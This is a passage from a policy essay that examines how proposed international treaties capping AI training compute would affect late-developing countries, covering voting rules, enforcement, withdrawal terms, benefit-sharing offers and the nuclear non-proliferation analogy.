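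The treatment of old models also rests on a judgement from August 2025 that it was not obvious they could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, a treaty drafted now might have to restrict the leaders' existing models. That would be fairer to rival developers but worse for the people who use those models.

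### Which projects the ban would stop

The November draft would affect every national model discussed so far:

| Project | Training compute | Result under the November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT (further training of Llama) | 1.3 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Chariot-1, largest model | 3 × 10²³* | Needs approval |
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
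| Hypothetical Brazilian or Mexican model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model | 7 × 10²⁴* | Banned |

*Assuming 12 trillion training tokens and, for Sarvam's planned model, that a tenth of the parameters are active.

Latam-GPT used less compute than the others but would exceed the lower cap that applies to further training of existing models. Its developers would have had to stop after about 240 billion of their 300 billion tokens. Stopping there would have prevented no obvious danger, since Latam-GPT did much worse on a reasoning test than the Llama model it was built from.

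Inspectors would also have to approve some very small projects. Based on prices from Latam-GPT's head of pre-training, a training run of 10²² operations costs about $14,000, or perhaps $40,000 in practice. The smallest Chariot-1 model can run on a phone, but training it on more than about 2.2 trillion tokens would require approval from both superpowers.

The rule on chip clusters would be harder on small owners than on large ones. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s could stay in place if its owner installed monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues want owners of fewer than 1,000 H100s to move them into a limited number of shared facilities. A university in Nairobi with 24 H100s might have to put them in someone else's building and use them remotely.

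The research ban could do latecomers even more harm. A country with few chips can hardly catch up except through efficient training methods like DeepSeek's, and the treaty would restrict research into them. Scher and colleagues have a strong reason for this restriction. If training methods kept improving, a group with a small, hidden cluster could eventually build the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

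### Who would decide

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that runs the November treaty, though they could admit other members. The council could act only when both countries agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Any country could recommend an amendment, but the council would not have to adopt it. An amendment that both powers supported would take effect for everyone.

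Ordinary members would have less formal power over amendments than they have under the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could respond faster as AI changes. The two powers would pay the regular budget, sparing poorer countries the cost.

Treaties with the same training limits could have very different voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every member one vote in a general conference. Its council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected to represent different regions. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the five permanent members could neither pass one alone nor veto it. Any country could block an amendment to the treaty.

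The two versions also treat commercial secrets differently. Under the November draft, Sarvam would have to show its code and data to inspectors from the countries where its strongest competitors are. Under the website version, the agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation. If the agency did not reply to an application within 30 days, the developer could normally go ahead, but the agency could extend this period.

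The website version would largely meet Mia Mottley's demand that every state have a chance to shape the rules. But it would not let Sarvam train a larger model, because the compute limits are the same.

### States that stay outside

A country that refused to join the November treaty would face severe restrictions on buying chips. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in modern smartphones. The country could still rent monitored chips abroad, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too, and cut off its access to AI models.

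They describe the right to own and make chips as an incentive to join. But a government that signs because its factories would otherwise run out of ordinary chips has consented only in a weak sense. That does little to answer the objection's fifth premise, which requires real consent or fair compensation.

Scher and colleagues justify the pressure by arguing that one violator anywhere could endanger everyone. The nuclear treaty has survived four other countries acquiring the bomb, but they consider a single superintelligence built outside their treaty as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

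If the draft treaties are right about the danger, exempting late-developing countries would defeat their purpose. This argument applies equally to a laboratory in San Francisco and one in Nairobi, but it does not justify leaving the council to two countries.

The treaty lets members use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a suspected violator. It treats anyone who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. That would include a Kenyan laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, for perhaps $3 million, even though stronger models would still be on sale.

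One objection is that enforcement would fall hardest on weak states. Other countries are very unlikely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Each could also block the council from ordering a challenge inspection or finding a violation, because the council needs both to agree. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for forceful action include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the American and Israeli air strikes there in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, all against countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea, by contrast, faced sanctions after its first nuclear test and kept its weapons.

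The draft sets some limits on attacks. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. The treaty also forbids annexation and regime change. The council would review each attack, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Under the majority voting in the website version, neither country could block a finding alone, though it could still ignore one.

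Locks built into chips might enforce a limit more evenly than armies would, because a locked chip in Texas would be subject to the same limit as one in Nairobi. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ceiling on training, enforced through such locks together with chip registers, licences and export controls. However, the leaders already own most of the unlocked chips, and whoever issued the licences could favour their friends. Experts would also revise the ceiling as training methods improved, usually by lowering it, which would bring more latecomers under the limit.

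### Leaving the treaty

The November treaty has no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or hand them over. If it later resumed dangerous work, the remaining members could still use force against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. Every member faces the same terms, but probably only China could seriously pressure the United States to comply, while either power could force Kenya to.

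Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A fixed term would give latecomers some bargaining power, because the leaders would need their consent to renew the limits. The nuclear powers escaped this pressure when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995. But Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could make the decision if unanimity seemed too unlikely, and latecomers left out of that group would lose their leverage. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, but not whether poorer countries had gained anything from the pause.

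The withdrawal clause is worse for latecomers. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that a country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to roughly match them. Members could then leave on four months' notice, so that they had time to stay ahead; the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If India or Brazil were the country catching up, its progress would release the leaders from their own limits.

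Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The leading countries could achieve this by persuading any country that has such a chance to join, and a country able to upset the agreement could demand a lot in return for joining.

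## Replies in defence of frontier restrictions, and offers to share the benefits

The draft treaties are based on the assumption that a dangerous model in any country threatens people in all countries. If so, late-developing countries could gain from restraint in the United States and China even if they also had to give something up. Defenders of frontier restrictions add that safety research helps every country, that weak countries would fare worse without agreed rules, and that developing countries have more influence than most people assume. Some also propose compensating these countries with models, chips, money or knowledge.

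### A danger that crosses borders

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI project, predicts that countries not taking part in an AI race are likely to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous systems. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, explain that poorer states have fewer resources to absorb a shock. A 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica led the government to declare a national emergency and cost the country about 2.4% of a year's output.

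Wiaterek and colleagues also cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries $4.12 billion in 2021, or 10% of their output. These figures are inconsistent, because Africa's output that year was more than $2.5 trillion, and $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of that. The attack on Costa Rica is much better evidence, although the attackers did not need a frontier model.

A rough calculation suggests when a slowdown would save a country more than it lost. Suppose that AI would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by a further 0.4% each year for ten years, in line with the International Monetary Fund's estimate, and that a slowdown delayed all of this by a year. Output would be 0.4% lower in each of the ten years, a total loss of 4% of one year's output. A country that avoided two attacks as costly as Costa Rica's would save 4.8%, though nobody knows how many attacks a slowdown would prevent.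 The loss would probably be smaller than 4%, because people could keep using existing models, but it would be far larger if the World Bank's hope of a century's development in a decade is realistic.

Critics reply that the exclusion is certain while the risks are not. The risks are uncertain, but people insure against fires that will probably never happen, and a country that could not afford to recover from a disaster has more reason to insure than one that could. The harm from exclusion is also uncertain. A Malaysian company that cannot get a chip licence has clearly lost something, but the Indian and Latin American models built so far fall below the compute thresholds that trigger heavier duties under the rules now in force.

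Restrictions can also leave weak countries more exposed to cyberattacks. When Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model to repair their software, none of the countries the Financial Times named was in Africa or Latin America. Slowing attackers helps Kenyan banks only if they can use the extra time. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest sharing AI tools for cyberdefence, because stopping an attack in one country can protect others. They compare this to how the United States shares satellite-tracking data, even with China, to prevent collisions in orbit.

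According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued at the Delhi summit in February 2026 that governments must co-ordinate to ensure that developers build only safe systems, because the harms cross borders. This shared danger does not settle who should decide the rules, and Costa Rica could use the same argument to demand a vote on them. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complained in November that most of the world still has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

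### Safety research as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and its supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether this concept helps with the risks of advanced AI. The group included researchers from Oxford, Beijing and Dubai.

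A published method for finding a model's dangerous abilities fits the definition of a public good well, because Kenyan testers can use it without preventing British testers from doing so. Companies have little reason to pay for research that mostly benefits others, so governments have a good case for funding it.

This is a sound argument for publishing safety research but a poor one for restricting chips. A chip can only be in one country at a time, and licences are designed to exclude some buyers. Defenders of chip controls therefore have to show that the controls themselves prevent harm.

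Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety also helps a technology spread, because people adopt what they trust. Their example is M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile-payment service whose security and institutional backing reassured customers. Yet Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, four years before the country passed a general law on payment systems. A strict licensing law might have kept the service off the market. M-PESA's success is a reason to make products safe, but it is little evidence on whether governments should limit who may build the most capable models.

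Free research also does little for a country that has nobody to apply it. Digital Watch reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in Delhi that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said poorer countries could learn to defend themselves by joining large technology companies in exercises that simulate AI attacks. If nobody pays for such agencies and exercises, the benefits of safety research will go mainly to countries that already have experts.

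### The alternative to an agreement

Another defence is that poorer countries that reject international rules will still face whatever restrictions the United States chooses, along with the risks of an unregulated race. Recent history supports this. Without any international agreement, the United States has proposed a cap on chips for about 120 countries, cut off foreign users of two models and required licences for Malaysia and Brazil, and no foreign government had a vote on these decisions. The MAGIC proposal argues that a treaty would let countries outside the race influence the direction of AI and share its benefits.

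An agreement would help only if it replaced these controls, and a government could sign a treaty and still keep its own chip rules. Some agreements would add barriers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan under which an international body would certify countries, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that failed certification could then lose suppliers that American rules had allowed it to use.

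Dennis and colleagues describe a more cynical possibility, in which a leading state restricts technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its lead. To judge whether such an offer is generous, a country should compare it with what it could have bought before the restriction.

The race between AI developers has also benefited poorer countries, because it has helped to lower the price of using AI and has produced open models close to the frontier. But researchers worry that competing developers will skip safety tests to release products sooner. A government that thinks the danger is small may reasonably prefer the race to a treaty, while one that takes the danger seriously has to consider that its people would bear the consequences of skipped tests without sharing in the companies' profits.

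### Southern influence

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, reject the common assumption that countries of the Global South can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. They give three technical reasons, each involving an activity that the host government could regulate. Developers could train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres in countries such as India and Singapore. They could hire people there to rate a model's answers, a standard step in training. Local teams could also retrain an open model into something more dangerous.

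The fourth reason is diplomatic. Developing countries have helped design and use many international rules, and their arguments about public health influenced the rules on medicine patents. Abungu and colleagues expect these countries' views on AI to matter too. Countries that come to see highly capable AI as essential to development may resist limits on it.

Events since 2023 have weakened the technical argument. Abungu and colleagues thought the United States was unlikely to ban India from buying the most powerful chips, but little more than a year later it proposed to cap India's supply. They also used 10 megawatts as the minimum for a data centre that could train the most capable models. That is enough power for about 7,000 H100s, which would need over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

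The American regulation of November 2026 both supports and weakens the case made by Abungu and colleagues. It introduced licences for five countries, all of which they had named as hosts of data centres, so they were right that these places would matter. But it was Washington that used the data centres to impose rules, because it controlled the supply of chips.

Hosts would have more influence as a group than alone. If only Malaysia required safety checks, a developer could move its work to Thailand. Digital Watch describes an AI safety network that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up under Malaysia's chairmanship in 2025. If its members agreed on the same checks, developers would find them harder to avoid. India has a large market to bargain with. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could demand both access to frontier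 models and the means to build its own. However, its market did not protect it from the June cut-off.

### A right or a payment

Defenders who accept that latecomers lose something often propose benefit-sharing, which Dennis and colleagues define as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. People support it for two reasons that are hard to reconcile.

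Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast the Chamberlen family of London, who kept their obstetric forceps secret for generations while mothers and babies died elsewhere, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying.

They base the claim to benefit from AI on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the worldwide effort that produces knowledge, and injustice in the global economy. They concede that people do not yet need AI for most of their basic rights. They also distinguish this claim from a right to help govern the technology, though they think people probably have both in many cases.

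Others see benefit-sharing as a bargain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the Nagoya Protocol, which it crudely describes as a deal to pay for genetic resources. *International Agreements on AI Safety* likewise suggests sharing AI resources to persuade countries behind the frontier to sign an agreement.

If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, Kenya already has a claim to some access to AI, so an AI leader would have to offer more than that to compensate it fairly for accepting limits. A bargain also depends on the supplier keeping its promises. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that poorer countries have usually given up genetic material without getting the resulting benefits, such as products for pandemics. They add that the word "sharing" may itself reflect dependency.

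### What the leaders could share

Dennis and colleagues compare offers to share resources, offers of access to models, and offers to share financial proceeds. They treat a say in decisions as a possible addition. The offers differ in how much the AI leaders give up and how far a recipient can rely on what is offered.

| Offer | Cost to the leaders | Can the supplier revoke it? | Build or only use? |
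|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Server time and lost sales | Yes, overnight | Use |
| Open-weight models | Lost sales and a risk of misuse | No, but it can withhold the next version | Use and adapt |
| Reserved computing in a foreign data centre | Scarce chips | Yes | Build, while access lasts |
| Chips delivered to the country | Scarce chips and less control | Not easily, but it can refuse replacements | Build |
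| Money | A visible cost to taxpayers or shareholders | Future payments only | Either, if sellers will supply |
| Technology transfer and training | Part of their technical lead | No, once people have learned | Build |
| A share in decisions | Control | Depends on the treaty | Neither directly |

Access to finished models is the easiest benefit to offer. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. A government can also interrupt this kind of access, as the June cut-off showed.

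Cloud providers can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage. For a country that wants to build models, it is the main weakness of cloud computing. Delivered chips are safer for the recipient but harder for the supplier to supervise. The supplier might insist on monitoring devices in the chips, which would let foreigners oversee how a Kenyan laboratory uses the chips.

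Money is the most flexible offer, but promises of it have a poor record. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. OpenAI originally limited its investors' returns with a similar aim, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the limit.

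Technology transfer is the most useful offer for a country that wants to build its own models, provided the people it trains stay. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 remained there. Technology transfer is also the most difficult offer for defenders of restrictions, because it increases the number of organisations that could build a dangerous model, as do large deliveries of chips.

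Giving recipients a share in decisions would not supply chips or money, but it could make the other offers more reliable. A supplier could not easily threaten to cut off a recipient if it first had to convince a council that included recipients.

A country may not need to build frontier models to prosper. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) considers a future in which robots do most valuable work, and advises poor countries to help their firms acquire as many productive machines as possible. A factory in Nairobi could own its robots and run them on someone else's open model. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) warns that indebted governments have little money for AI industries but can make it easier for businesses to adopt AI. Both views support spending on the use of AI, provided that nobody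 can suddenly cut off access to the models.

### What nuclear assistance teaches

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) used a mathematical model to study whether a similar exchange could prevent a dangerous AI race. In the model, a leader and a follower do research over many periods, each trying to reach a decisive breakthrough first, and some of their discoveries harm everyone. Under the proposed deal, the follower stops pursuing one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

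In this model, sharing knowledge can work when payments would fail. Suppose the leader promises the follower a yearly payment to stay out of the race. After some years the follower would be too far behind to compete, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader instead made a single large payment, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. The deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

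When the rewards are high, a deal depends on the gap between leader and follower. If the gap is too small, the follower has too good a chance of winning to drop out, and if it is too large, the leader has no need to make an offer. China could plausibly get such a deal from the United States, but Kenya could not, because it has no frontier project to give up. The countries that most need help will therefore get the least if leaders share benefits only to persuade rivals to drop out.

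The nuclear evidence is mixed. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, and they think civilian assistance helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to go without. American protection and other pressures also restrained many countries. Ukraine is a discouraging example for anyone considering such a bargain, because Russia promised to respect its borders when it gave up Soviet warheads, then later invaded.

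Researchers also disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance spreads nuclear weapons. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) describes a growing literature suggesting that foreign nuclear assistance is an important factor in whether states pursue nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) attributes the limited spread of weapons largely to governments that feared it and acted to prevent it. On this account, sharing nuclear technology was fairly safe because suppliers also monitored recipients.

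Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear co-operation may often hold back a developing country's ability to make nuclear weapons. That would reassure a supplier. But if AI assistance had the same effect, a country that accepted help hoping to build its own models might end up less able to do so.

Countries that joined the International Atomic Energy Agency for technical assistance also found that the help came with conditions, and that the terms could change. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), by the 1960s the agency's dominant members were talking about inspections as much as assistance. A country negotiating over AI should therefore get the conditions in writing before it gives anything up.

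### Institutions and money so far

Several proposals would have a new institution share the benefits of AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. It could pool money from governments and negotiate with companies, much as international health organisations do for vaccines. Under another proposal, MAGIC would give member countries some benefits from its research but would select its researchers carefully. The proposal predicts that countries would join even without access to the internal research, so most members would use MAGIC's models without learning to build them.

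The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) offered more immediate ideas for the Delhi summit, drawn from a workshop of experts from rich and poor countries:

- India's public supercomputers could host multilingual models, train developers from partner countries and give them free computing time.
- Researchers from developing countries could report on the benefits and harms of AI already in use there.
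- Patent pools and cheaper licences could widen access to AI methods, as they have for some medicines.
- Countries with the same need, such as computing power or skills, could form coalitions regardless of region.

These offers would help countries use and adapt AI, and the supercomputers would be in India instead of the United States or China. But Kenya would still depend on another government for computing time.

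Governments and companies had promised some money before the Delhi summit. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million) to AI for development in Africa. In 2024 the United States pledged another $100 million through a partnership on AI for developing countries, or about one and a half cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers, though the programme is partly a commercial investment.

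Dennis and colleagues judged in early 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to be a global scheme. None of the initiatives' funding was payment for accepting limits on AI. In September 2026, the Congolese prime minister was still calling for a fund to build capacity.

### What $100 million would buy for Kenya

Dennis and colleagues estimate that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or $216 a year. If Kenya received $100 million, the size of the American pledge, and spent it all at that price, it could buy a year's use for 463,000 people, about one Kenyan in 120.

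Kenya could instead buy chips. It would get 4,000 H100s at $25,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, networks or staff. They would need about 5.6 megawatts of electricity, costing roughly $7 million a year at an assumed 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a year and repeat the main training run of India's Sarvam 105B in under a week. Renting the computing power for a run of that size would cost perhaps $2 million to $3 million.

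| Use of the $100 million | What Kenya gets | What it has a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a leading model | A year's moderate use for 463,000 people | What they learned and made with it |
| Rented computing | 30 to 50 training runs the size of Sarvam 105B's | The trained models |
| Chips | 4,000 H100s | Ageing chips and large running costs |
| Cash payments | A month's average output for about 600,000 people | What they bought |

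None of these would put Kenya at the frontier. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that a single training run could need $1 billion of computing power by 2027, ten times the grant. But rented computing would be enough for a serious national model if Kenya also had the engineers and data. Model access would reach more people sooner, though only 37% of sub-Saharan Africans were online in 2023. For many of those still offline, a phone and a reliable connection would be more useful than rented computing or model access.

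If the cost of using a model fell by 90%, the same money would serve 4.6 million people. Kenya would therefore do better to ask for money it could spend with any supplier over several years than for $100 million of credit with one company. It would then benefit as prices fell, and could switch to another model if Washington or the company cut it off.
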